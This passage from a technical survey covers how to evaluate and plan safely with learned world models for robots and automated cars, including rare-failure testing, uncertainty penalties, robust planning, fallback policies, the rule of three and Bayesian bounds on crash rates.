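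Suppose 90% of the fast plan's collisions happen in the 1% of conditions where a parked van hides the kerb. A trial in those conditions has a 9% chance of a collision. If engineers run 150 of their 300 real trials there, on a test track with a soft dummy, they should see 13 or 14 collisions and can estimate this part of the risk with a relative error of about 26%. The other 150 trials have a 98% chance of producing no collisions, so the estimate of the total risk would usually be about 9 in 10,000, when the true rate is 10 in 10,000.

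This works only if the engineers know which conditions are risky and how often they occur in ordinary driving. They can't estimate the risk from the forecasts that missed the collisions, but they could use a rule about blocked views or a failure predictor trained on weaker versions of the system.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses trials in batches. After each batch on the target system, the method uses the new results and those from a cheaper system to update its estimate of where the target will fail. It also favours conditions unlike those already tested. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods in tests that included driving, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. Like adaptive stress testing, it finds failures without estimating how often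 they occur.

Another option is to compare near misses. In the earlier example of parked vehicles, the predictor made every gap 10 centimetres too wide, so it forecast contact in 1 in a million passes when the true rate was 1 in 100,000. In 300 paired passes there would almost certainly be no contact, but every pair would show the 10-centimetre error. Subtracting 10 centimetres from all the simulated gaps would correct the forecast rate to 1 in 100,000. This assumes the error is the same in ordinary passes as in those that end in contact. If the car sometimes fails to detect a vehicle, the ordinary passes won't reveal it.

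### Predictors that turn failures into successes

A hand-built simulator takes work for every new scene, so researchers have begun to evaluate robot policies inside learned video predictors. These predictors can reduce the number of real trials only if they forecast failure when the real robot fails, but tests in 2026 found that they often forecast success instead.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) altered recorded robot actions that had succeeded in ways that should cause failure, such as weakening the grip or letting go too early, and gave the altered actions to 12 predictor configurations. Nine of the 12 showed the failure less than half the time. Further training on one robot's successful runs raised one predictor's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it showed from 49% to 23%. The researchers did not carry out the altered actions,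 so some might have succeeded.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, carried out plans in simulation and on a real robot arm. One widely used type of predictor scores each plan from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to succeed. On a set of simulated tasks, a published predictor of this type scored 79% of the 484 failed action sequences above 0.5. Its average score was almost the same for successes and failures, so it could not distinguish between them.

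They then trained the predictor on altered actions with known outcomes, including those that still succeeded. The share of failures wrongly forecast as successes fell from 79% to 30%, and stayed at or below 43% in three repeats of the training. The share of successes wrongly forecast as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Under Iyanda and Arief's exact formula, using these yes-or-no forecasts in prediction-powered inference would remove about 8% of the estimate's variance, up from 1% before the extra training. If failures occurred in 1 in 1,000 trials instead of 29%, the retrained predictor would remove less than 0.1%.

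On the real arm, a video predictor trained only on successes produced forecasts that resembled success for 65 of 71 failures, according to an automatic measure of image similarity. That measure exaggerates the problem. In a separate test with 15 failures, it classified 13 forecasts as successes, while human judges classified eight as successes. After the predictor was trained on failures, the judges classified none of its forecasts as successes.

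*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar pattern with two-armed robots in simulation. Its baseline predictor wrongly predicted task completion after failed grasps, and it overestimated success most for policies that rarely succeeded. Training on altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Some automatic video scores are a poor guide to a predictor's reliability. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with human ratings of predicted runs. The ratings depended first on whether the predicted outcome matched the real one and then on visual quality. Predictors with sharper images tended to get better ratings, but those with steadier backgrounds tended to get worse ones. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background, even though it doesn't reflect the robot's actions.

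### The right success rate with the wrong failures

Even if a predictor gets a policy's success rate right, it may be wrong about how the policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldFailBench* with seven learned predictors. They ran each policy in a reference environment and again inside each predictor, where the policy acted on generated images. The reference environments were two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and a real humanoid robot, the G1.

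Experts labelled every failure by type and by the stage of the task where it occurred. In a planning failure, the robot attempted the wrong thing, such as picking up the basket instead of the cloth. In an execution failure, it attempted the right thing but carried it out badly. The table shows how well the predictors reproduced differences between five policies on RoboTwin's 20 tasks, with 1 meaning perfect correlation.

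| Where the policies ran | Success rate | Planning failures | Execution failures | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference simulator, second run | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

DW05 agreed best with the reference on success rates but almost never agreed with it on where the policies failed. The other four predictors had correlations near or below zero even for success rates, so the evidence that a predictor can get the success rate right but the failures wrong comes mainly from DW05. Each correlation also uses only five policies, although the researchers averaged over many tasks.

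Some of the errors were pessimistic. In one LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a soup can in 18% to 36% of reference runs, but in 98% to 100% of runs inside the predictor DreamDojo. Flaws in the generated images may have made the policies perform worse. On the G1, the predictor A2World reproduced differences in failure type fairly well for sweeping up trash (correlation 0.51) but not for collecting clothes (−0.21).

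Zhang and colleagues also looked for *failure boundaries*, where a small change in the scene makes a policy much less reliable. They found 60 such changes in RoboTwin, measured the success rates again with fresh runs, and compared them with the predictors' rates. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the predictor understated the change. Some of this understatement comes from choosing sharp changes, since a predictor can't overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. But the predictors also often got the direction wrong. One policy always picked up a bottle at −60 degrees and never did at −80 degrees. Four of the seven predictors forecast a higher success rate at −80 degrees, one forecast no change, and two forecast a drop of only 20 percentage points.

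An error that changes this much over 20 degrees is hard to correct with a few real trials. If engineers ran all their paired trials with the bottle near −60 degrees, they could measure the predictor's error there accurately and still not learn that the policy always fails at −80.

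## Planning that allows for the predictor's errors

A planner can make safer choices if it has an estimate of where its predictor is likely to be wrong. Several methods supply this estimate and use it to adjust the plan by adding a penalty, planning for the worst case, leaving a safety margin, or handing control to a simpler, safer policy.

### Penalising disagreement

A common estimate comes from an *ensemble*, which here means several predictors trained on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where the data are plentiful. Where the data are thin, each predictor fills the gap differently, so their forecasts spread out. The planner adds this spread to the cost:

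penalised cost = *c*(*s*) + λ × *u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *u* is the uncertainty about what follows from action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight given to that uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards, with the penalty subtracted.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established the approach of penalising uncertainty for systems that learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO applies the penalty at every step, while MOReL ends a simulated run in a heavily penalised state once the predictors disagree too much. In the tests in *MOPO* (2020), using a penalty clearly worked better than using none. The standard version of MOPO measured uncertainty by the spread of outcomes in each predictor's own forecast, which worked better than disagreement between predictors on tasks unlike the training data. But that spread includes ordinary randomness, so the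 penalty also applies where the predictor models that randomness well.

Later methods build on both. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that applies a graded penalty in familiar regions and cuts off imagined runs that enter unfamiliar ones. *WOMBET* (2026) uses the penalty in model predictive control and proves that the penalised score never exceeds the true score. The proof assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the predictor's real error, which is hard to establish for a rare hazard.

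The predicted costs of the fast and slow plans were 1 and 11. For the slow plan to win, the penalty must add over 10 more to the fast plan than to the slow one:

λ > 10 / (*u*_fast − *u*_slow)

Suppose *u* is the spread between the predictors' forecasts of the car's position. If the spread is 0.5 metres for the fast plan and 0.1 metres for the slow one, λ must exceed 25. If the spreads are 0.2 and 0.1 metres, λ must exceed 100. If the spread is the same for both plans, no value of λ is large enough.

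Disagreement shows how unfamiliar a plan is, so a larger λ can favour a plan that is familiar but dangerous. For example, if the predictors disagree more about the slow plan, a larger λ favours the fast plan even more. This could easily happen, because a log of ordinary driving may contain far more fast drives than slow ones.

### Planning for the worst plausible predictor

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of decisions made step by step under uncertainty. A *robust* one replaces the single predictor with a set *F* of plausible predictors, and the planner picks the plan that minimises

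max over *f* in *F* of J_*f*(plan)

where J_*f* is the plan's expected cost according to predictor *f*. Unlike the worst-case option on LeCun's slides, which takes the worst *future* from a single predictor, robust planning still counts a collision in proportion to its probability, but uses the most pessimistic estimate of that probability.

Suppose one of 20 predictors correctly predicts a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 for the fast plan, and the other 19 predict 1 in 100,000. All 20 predict 1 in 100,000 for the slow plan. Averaging the predictions gives the fast plan a cost of about 6, which is still lower than the slow plan's 11. The fast plan's worst-case cost is 100, so a robust planner chooses the slow plan. But if the set of probabilities it considers went up to 1 in 1,000 for both plans, their worst-case costs would be 100 and 110, and it would choose the fast plan.

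LAMBDA, a method from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), samples several predictors from a distribution over plausible ones and uses the highest of their cost estimates. Searching a continuous set of predictors exactly is usually impractical. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues avoid this search with a method called SOOPER. Their set contains every predictor whose forecasts lie within a certain number of standard deviations of a central forecast, and they prove that adding a large enough uncertainty penalty to the cost gives a figure at least as high as the worst case in the set. Conversely, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets uncertainty penalties as a soft form of robust planning.

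The proof requires a very large penalty when the hazard is severe. For example, a collision might have a cost of 100,000, with a discount of 0.99, a state described by four numbers and a set two standard deviations wide. Even if the predictor's uncertainty is only 1% of the system's natural noise, the formula then adds 594,000 to the cost of every step, or about six collisions. No plan could meet a cost limit with that penalty, so engineers have to use a smaller one that the proof doesn't cover.

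### Averaging the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of outcomes. If *C* is the total cost of a plan, then

CVaR_α = min over *z* of { *z* + E[max(*C* − *z*, 0)]/α }

The best *z* is the cost that the worst share α of outcomes reaches or exceeds. For either plan in the running example, as long as the predicted collision probability *p* is below α, this simplifies to

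CVaR_α = ordinary cost + 100,000 × *p*/α

With α at 1%, CVaR gives every collision 100 times its usual weight. This helps when the predictor ranks the risks correctly but underestimates them. If it gave the fast plan a collision probability of 1 in 50,000, twice the slow plan's, the expected costs would be 2 for the fast plan and 11 for the slow one. An ordinary planner would then choose the fast plan. The CVaRs would be 200 and 110, so a planner using CVaR would choose the slow plan.

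In the original example, however, the predictor gives both plans a collision probability of 1 in 100,000. Their CVaRs are 100 and 110, and the planner chooses the fast plan for any α. A collision to which the predictor gives zero probability also adds nothing to the CVaR. Drawing too few forecasts can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb.

CVaR can also make a planner very cautious. At the 1% level, the planner would accept almost 100 in ordinary costs to avoid a risk with an expected cost of 1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to reduce this caution during training by collecting data with a separate policy that seeks high rewards and judges safety by an optimistic estimate of the CVaR.

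### Leaving a margin below the cost limit

Some planners have a limit on total cost instead of trading cost against reward. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the predicted cost below the limit by a margin that grows with uncertainty. Their method, CAP, requires

Ê[ Σ γ^*t* ( *c* + κ*u* ) ] ≤ limit

If the added term is at least as large as the effect of the predictor's error at every step, any plan that meets this condition also meets the limit in reality.

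For a world with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty *u* from *n*, the number of times each action appears in the data for each state. Unlike a penalty based on disagreement, it stays high for a rarely tried action even when all the predictors agree. But it shrinks very slowly as *n* grows. In a grid of 64 squares with four possible actions and 95% confidence, it is about √(79/*n*), so reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 800 billion trials of every action in every square.

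The theoretical margin can be too strict for any plan to satisfy, so Ma and colleagues adjust κ after each real episode, raising it if the measured cost was above the limit and lowering it otherwise. CA-MAMBA adjusts its cost weight in a similar way, but κ multiplies the uncertainty, so it can penalise a plan even when the predicted cost is zero. In a speed-limited version of HalfCheetah, CAP exceeded the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. A standard method without a predictor needed ten times as much training to reach about the same reward, and exceeded the limit in 108 of about 1,000 episodes. When κ was fixed, low values led to violations and the highest prevented learning.

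κ, like CA-MAMBA's weight, adapts poorly when the hazard is rare. Nearly every run lowers κ, so the margin may be gone by the first crash.

### How wide a margin should be

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) measured the effect of increasing the margin, the minimum distance the planner tries to keep from the nearest hazard. A learned network estimates the distance to the hazard, and the planner also limits how quickly the robot may approach it. *Successive convexification* starts from a rough plan, replaces the predictor with a straight-line approximation near that plan, solves the easier problem and repeats.

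A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals, and each episode ended at its first contact with a hazard. On PointGoal1, which has eight hazards, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a half-metre margin. Reward peaked at 1.9 with a 10-centimetre margin and fell to 0.6 at half a metre.

In PointGoal2, violations fell from 37% of episodes with no margin to 13% at both 10 and 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at half a metre, where the average reward was negative. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes, but the rise from 4 violations to 13 is too large to put down to chance alone. PointGoal2 has 20 obstacles, so a wide margin around each leaves little free space. At half a metre, the method found no acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps, compared with none when there was no margin. It had no fallback, so it carried out an unacceptable plan on those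 steps.

Across both tasks and all margins of at least 10 centimetres, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. The predictor had therefore warned of most of these failures, which happened because the planner had no better plan. This is encouraging, but the predictor had the advantage of training data with many accidents and sensors that directly measured the distance to each kind of hazard. Only 329 of the 3,442 recorded runs for PointGoal2 had reached their full length without an accident.

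The model still overestimated reward. With a horizon of 10 steps, the planners received about 2.1 less than predicted, and with 30 steps about 2.5 less. These errors are large, given that the average reward per episode was seldom above 2. Younger attributes them to the method used to learn long-term value, which is designed to favour the better outcomes in the data. Successive convexification led to no more overestimation than planners that sample plans at random, and overall it was no safer either.

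### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) studied planners that reject any plan with a predicted cost above a threshold. They tried fixed thresholds from 1 to 25 on the predicted long-term cost. The robot hardly explored and learned little when the threshold was low, but violations rose steeply as it increased.

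The cost estimate changes during training, which is part of the difficulty. Early on, the robot's policy is unsafe, so the predicted long-term cost of almost every plan is above the threshold. Counting only the cost of the next three steps avoids this but allows too many violations. A threshold of 1 per three steps would permit about 70 in an episode of 200 steps.

SPOWL sets the threshold for accepting a plan by comparing it with a cautious policy trained alongside the planner. It predicts the reward and cost of the actions this policy would take, and keeps only plans predicted to do at least as well on both. If there are none, it follows the policy. The threshold adapts to what the robot can currently achieve, but the same model estimates the cost of both the plan and the policy, so if it misses a hazard on the plan, the comparison will favour the plan.

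### Shorter horizons and fallback actions

A shorter horizon gives errors less time to build up, which is the reason for the safe horizon described earlier. But it can prevent the planner from considering a hazard early enough to avoid it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If its planner looks only one second ahead, it does not consider a stationary obstacle until the car is 20 metres away.

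SPOWL plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the cost beyond that. In Younger's tests, longer horizons were safer for every planner, but each horizon used a separately trained model, which may explain some of the difference.

A fallback can prevent harm when the planner has no acceptable plan. SOOPER always has a conservative policy available. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the total reaches the limit, the conservative policy takes over. The estimate covers everything that would happen after the action so that the switch comes early enough for the conservative policy to work.

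Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics the conservative policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the conservative policy's reward and stayed within the limit.

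The guarantee requires that the conservative policy is safe and that the true system lies within the set of plausible predictors. Both assumptions are reasonable for a small car on a known track. On a road, the usual fallback is to brake, which can cause a rear-end collision. And if every plausible predictor misses the hazard, the planner won't switch to the conservative policy.

### When all the predictors miss the same hazard

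An ensemble can be useful for a hazard that appears even once in the data. Suppose 500 recorded runs contain one collision, and each of five predictors trains on its own random sample of 500 drawn from them with replacement. Each sample has a 37% chance of omitting the collision, but the chance that all five omit it is only 0.7%. Usually some samples include it and others don't, so the predictors' risk estimates differ. If the 500 runs contain no collisions, as is likely for a hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run, all five predictors can estimate the risk as zero, and their agreement will make that estimate look reliable.

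Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of three predictors on changes absent from the training data. The predictors were versions of DINO-WM, which LeCun helped develop, and the task was to push a T-shaped block across a simulated floor. The table shows how each change affected the average error in the block's predicted position and the disagreement between the predictors, where 1 means no effect.

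| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no physical change | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled, but the predictors agreed with each other more. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of runs there. The harmless change in lighting raised disagreement the most.

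The predictors received three video frames, enough to show how the block was moving, but they hardly used its motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed all signs of movement from the earlier frames, the forecast error changed by less than 3%. In the training data, the block moved only when something pushed it and friction never varied, so the predictors could do well without using its motion. Training a more varied set of predictors would not help if they all fail to use the same information. The ensemble was small and its members were trained far less than the published model, but the published model hardly used the motion either.

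Disagreement also becomes less informative further ahead. On familiar physics, its rank correlation with the real error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 at 15 steps. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem in predictors like those used by Dreamer, a widely used system that learns from imagined experience. When a forecast started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error kept growing. The forecasts seemed to drift towards familiar situations whether or not the real system would have gone there. They also overestimated reward, so a penalty on disagreement would miss many of the forecasts that overestimated it most.

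Comparing each forecast with the next observation worked better. The error measured this way doubled on the slippery floor, so a robot could detect after a step or two that the floor is slippery and slow down. Conformal safety filters use errors of this kind to set their limits. But the error can be measured only after the robot acts, which is too late if the first sign of the hazard is the collision.

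### The price of caution

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, a more cautious one. Each cell gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, few hazards | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Car robot, few hazards | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 |
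| Point robot, more hazards | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 |

With few hazards, SPOWL removed 97% of the point robot's safety cost and gave up only 2% of the reward. On the button task, it removed 95% of the cost but gave up 70% of the reward. SafeDreamer was even safer on that task, but it achieved almost nothing. Caution therefore loses more reward when the task itself takes the robot close to hazards than when a safe route is nearly as good as a dangerous one.

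SPOWL also had to make many mistakes to become this safe. On the first task, its safety cost averaged 0.0133 per step over five million training steps, or about 66,500 in total. Engineers can accept that total in a simulator, but not on a real system where each unit is a collision.

Penalties also fall on plans that are safe but unfamiliar. Suppose a new route is safe and would save 10, but the predictors disagree about it enough to add a penalty of 30. The planner will reject the route and never collect the data that would remove the penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a standard bound under which the resulting loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The bound grows as the best policy departs further from the recorded data.

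*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a range of policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, instead of choosing one fixed penalty, and selects between them according to the situation once the system starts collecting new data. SOOPER penalises uncertainty when checking whether an action is safe, but rewards it when deciding what to explore. The car can then try unfamiliar routes while the conservative policy can still take over, and each attempt lowers that route's penalty for the next attempt.

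## How much failure-free testing a plan needs

Penalties and margins can make a planner more careful, but they don't measure how safe it is. The most direct evidence of safety comes from running a plan many times and counting the failures. Even if no run fails, the plan may still have some chance of failing, and the number of runs determines how large that chance could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

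Suppose a plan's hazard probability is *h* and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials pass without a failure is

(1 − *h*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound on *h* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *h* gives

*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the hazard probability could still be 1%.

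In the running example, the fast plan is the better choice only if its hazard probability is below 1.1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 27,000 failure-free runs. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, if the true failure rate were above this bound, a failure-free record of that length would have at most a 5% chance of happening. The probability that the plan is safe isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on what the engineers knew before testing.

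The fast plan would very likely fail the test early. Its true hazard probability is 1 in 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of a collision within the first 3,000 runs. But some good plans would fail too. If the fast plan's hazard probability were 1 in 100,000, as the predictor estimates, it would still have a 24% chance of a collision during the 27,000 runs.

One failure raises the number of runs needed by more than half:

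| Failures seen | 95% upper bound after *n* runs | Runs needed to show less than 1.1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 27,200 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 43,100 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 57,200 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 70,500 |

Engineers should choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 27,200 runs, see one collision and extend the test to 43,100. A plan with a hazard probability at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension raises it to 9.4%.

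### Software that must almost never fail

In practice, testing can't show that a system meets a very strict target. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 1 in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, which is more than 340 years on a thousand computers running day and night.

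Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two ways to shorten this testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers fix bugs, also need far too much testing. They then considered running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1 in 1,000 of one version's failures coincides with a failure of the other, the joint rate is about 100 times higher. To rule that out, engineers would have to measure the joint failures, which takes as much testing as before. Ensembles of predictors have the same weakness when all their members miss the same hazard.

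Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined mathematical models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims this strong. Both papers concern what anyone can demonstrate, and a program may be that reliable even if no feasible test can show it.

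### 275 million miles

Fatal car crashes are a less extreme case, but they are still rare. US roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The required distance is 3 divided by the current rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

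Waymo, the robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly that far. Its published record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
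|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

This is strong evidence about common crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports that other researchers can check. It also raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

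The serious-injury figure depends on far fewer events. The percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For a count of three, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is very probably at least 85%. (Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't obtain a police report, so the count could rise.)

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the figures are 9 and 13, a difference that could easily be chance, so even this record is too short to show an improvement for every type of crash.

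Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Counting one death per crash, even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one fatal crash the bound would be 1.75, and with three it would be 2.9.

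This comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's figures cover city streets. Measuring the fatality rate would take far more miles than bounding it. If Waymo's true rate were a fifth of the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 44 billion miles.

The large drop in serious crashes makes a drop in fatal ones likely, because many of the causes are the same. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results concern the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, so they don't address crashes that only an automated car would cause.

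### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the fast plan completes its 27,200 runs in 272 days, with 100 runs a day on the same streets in the same weather. If the day's conditions decide whether the car crashes, all 100 runs have the same outcome. The engineers then have only 272 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1.1%, a hundred times higher than they think.

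A clean record can't reveal this problem, because one would expect 100 successes in a row from either a safe plan or strongly linked trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that, for an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent, a record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than one with none. A failure followed by successes shows that the outcome can change from one mile to the next.

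The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If night driving rises from 10% of runs to 20%, and no condition becomes more than twice as common, the hazard probability can at most double. The bound after 27,200 clean runs would then become 2.2 in 10,000. The test gives no bound for conditions that never came up in it. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, so driving in them gives no bound for snow.

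A software update changes the system that was tested. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, partly because dividing them would leave too few for each. Suppose 20 releases had each driven an equal share, about 13.6 million miles. For a release with no deaths, the upper bound would be 22 deaths per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's aim of measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about next month's release.

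Engineers can often work out which situations a change to ordinary code affects, but retraining a predictor can change every forecast slightly, and the planner may then exploit mistakes that the old predictor didn't make. Even with an unchanged predictor, a planner chooses different plans in different situations, so engineers can learn little about one plan from the record of another. They should therefore count each trial as a test of the whole planner in a randomly drawn situation.

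Repeated retraining also gives an unsafe system more chances to pass. Suppose a team retrains after every failed test and repeats the 27,200-run test. If each version has a hazard probability right at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass.

### Carrying evidence over

Starting from zero after every update wastes much of what engineers know. Bayesian methods let them combine the new trials with earlier evidence in the form of a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of *h* before the test.

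The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every value of *h* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, there is then a 95% probability that *h* is below 3/*n*, the same figure as before but now a direct statement about the plan. It also gives the chance of getting through another *s* runs without a failure:

*n*/(*n* + *s*)

After 27,200 runs without a failure, there is only an even chance that the next 27,200 will also be failure-free. The chance of at least one failure in the next 2,720 runs is about 9%.

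A more informative prior can include evidence from earlier runs. Suppose the previous version of a planner completed 20,000 clean runs, and the engineers decide that each is worth half a run of the new version. They start with the equivalent of 10,000 clean runs and need about 17,200 more. This reduces the testing by over a third, but the weight of one half is a judgement, and the engineers can't learn from the new trials that it was too generous until one fails.

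A complete prior distribution is also hard to justify. An engineer may be able to defend a statement like "I am 90% confident that the hazard probability is below 1 in 100,000" without knowing how to spread the other 10%. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial statement like this. It uses the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the statement would give after the test.

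Let *a* be the engineers' prior confidence that *h* is at most a target *g*, and let *b* be the larger value that they want to rule out. In the formula that Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use, the worst prior puts all of *a* at the target itself and everything else just above *b*. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that *h* is at most *b* is at least

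*a*(1 − *g*)^*n* / [*a*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

For the fast plan, *b* is 1.1 in 10,000. With a target of 1 in 100,000, the number of clean runs needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on *a*:

| Prior confidence that *h* is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, engineers who are already 95% sure need no test, which is a reason to use the method with caution. The target also has to be well below the limit. If the engineers are 90% confident only that *h* is at most 1 in 10,000, they need about 75,000 clean runs, because a plan at 1 in 10,000 behaves almost exactly like one at 1.1 in 10,000.

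The same calculation reduces the RAND figure from 275 million miles without a death to 76 million for someone who is 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible.

After retraining, the engineers need a basis for this prior confidence. Suppose the old planner completed 300,000 clean runs, which with a flat prior gives 95% confidence that its hazard probability was at most 1 in 100,000. The engineers are 90% confident that retraining hasn't made it worse. Both statements hold with a probability of at least 85%, so the new version needs about 12,100 clean runs. If they are only 50% confident about the retraining, it needs 31,400, more than the rule of three would require. The number of runs therefore depends mostly on how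 well the engineers can predict the effect of retraining, and for a learned predictor they usually have little basis for high confidence. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the prior on test results, experience with comparable systems and formal interviews with experts. They also suggest repeating the calculation with other defensible values.

Another approach is to limit the stakes while there is little evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy vehicles in stages. Each stage is short enough that the record so far gives reasonable confidence of completing it safely, and a stage without failures justifies a longer one.

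### One failure and a sceptical prior

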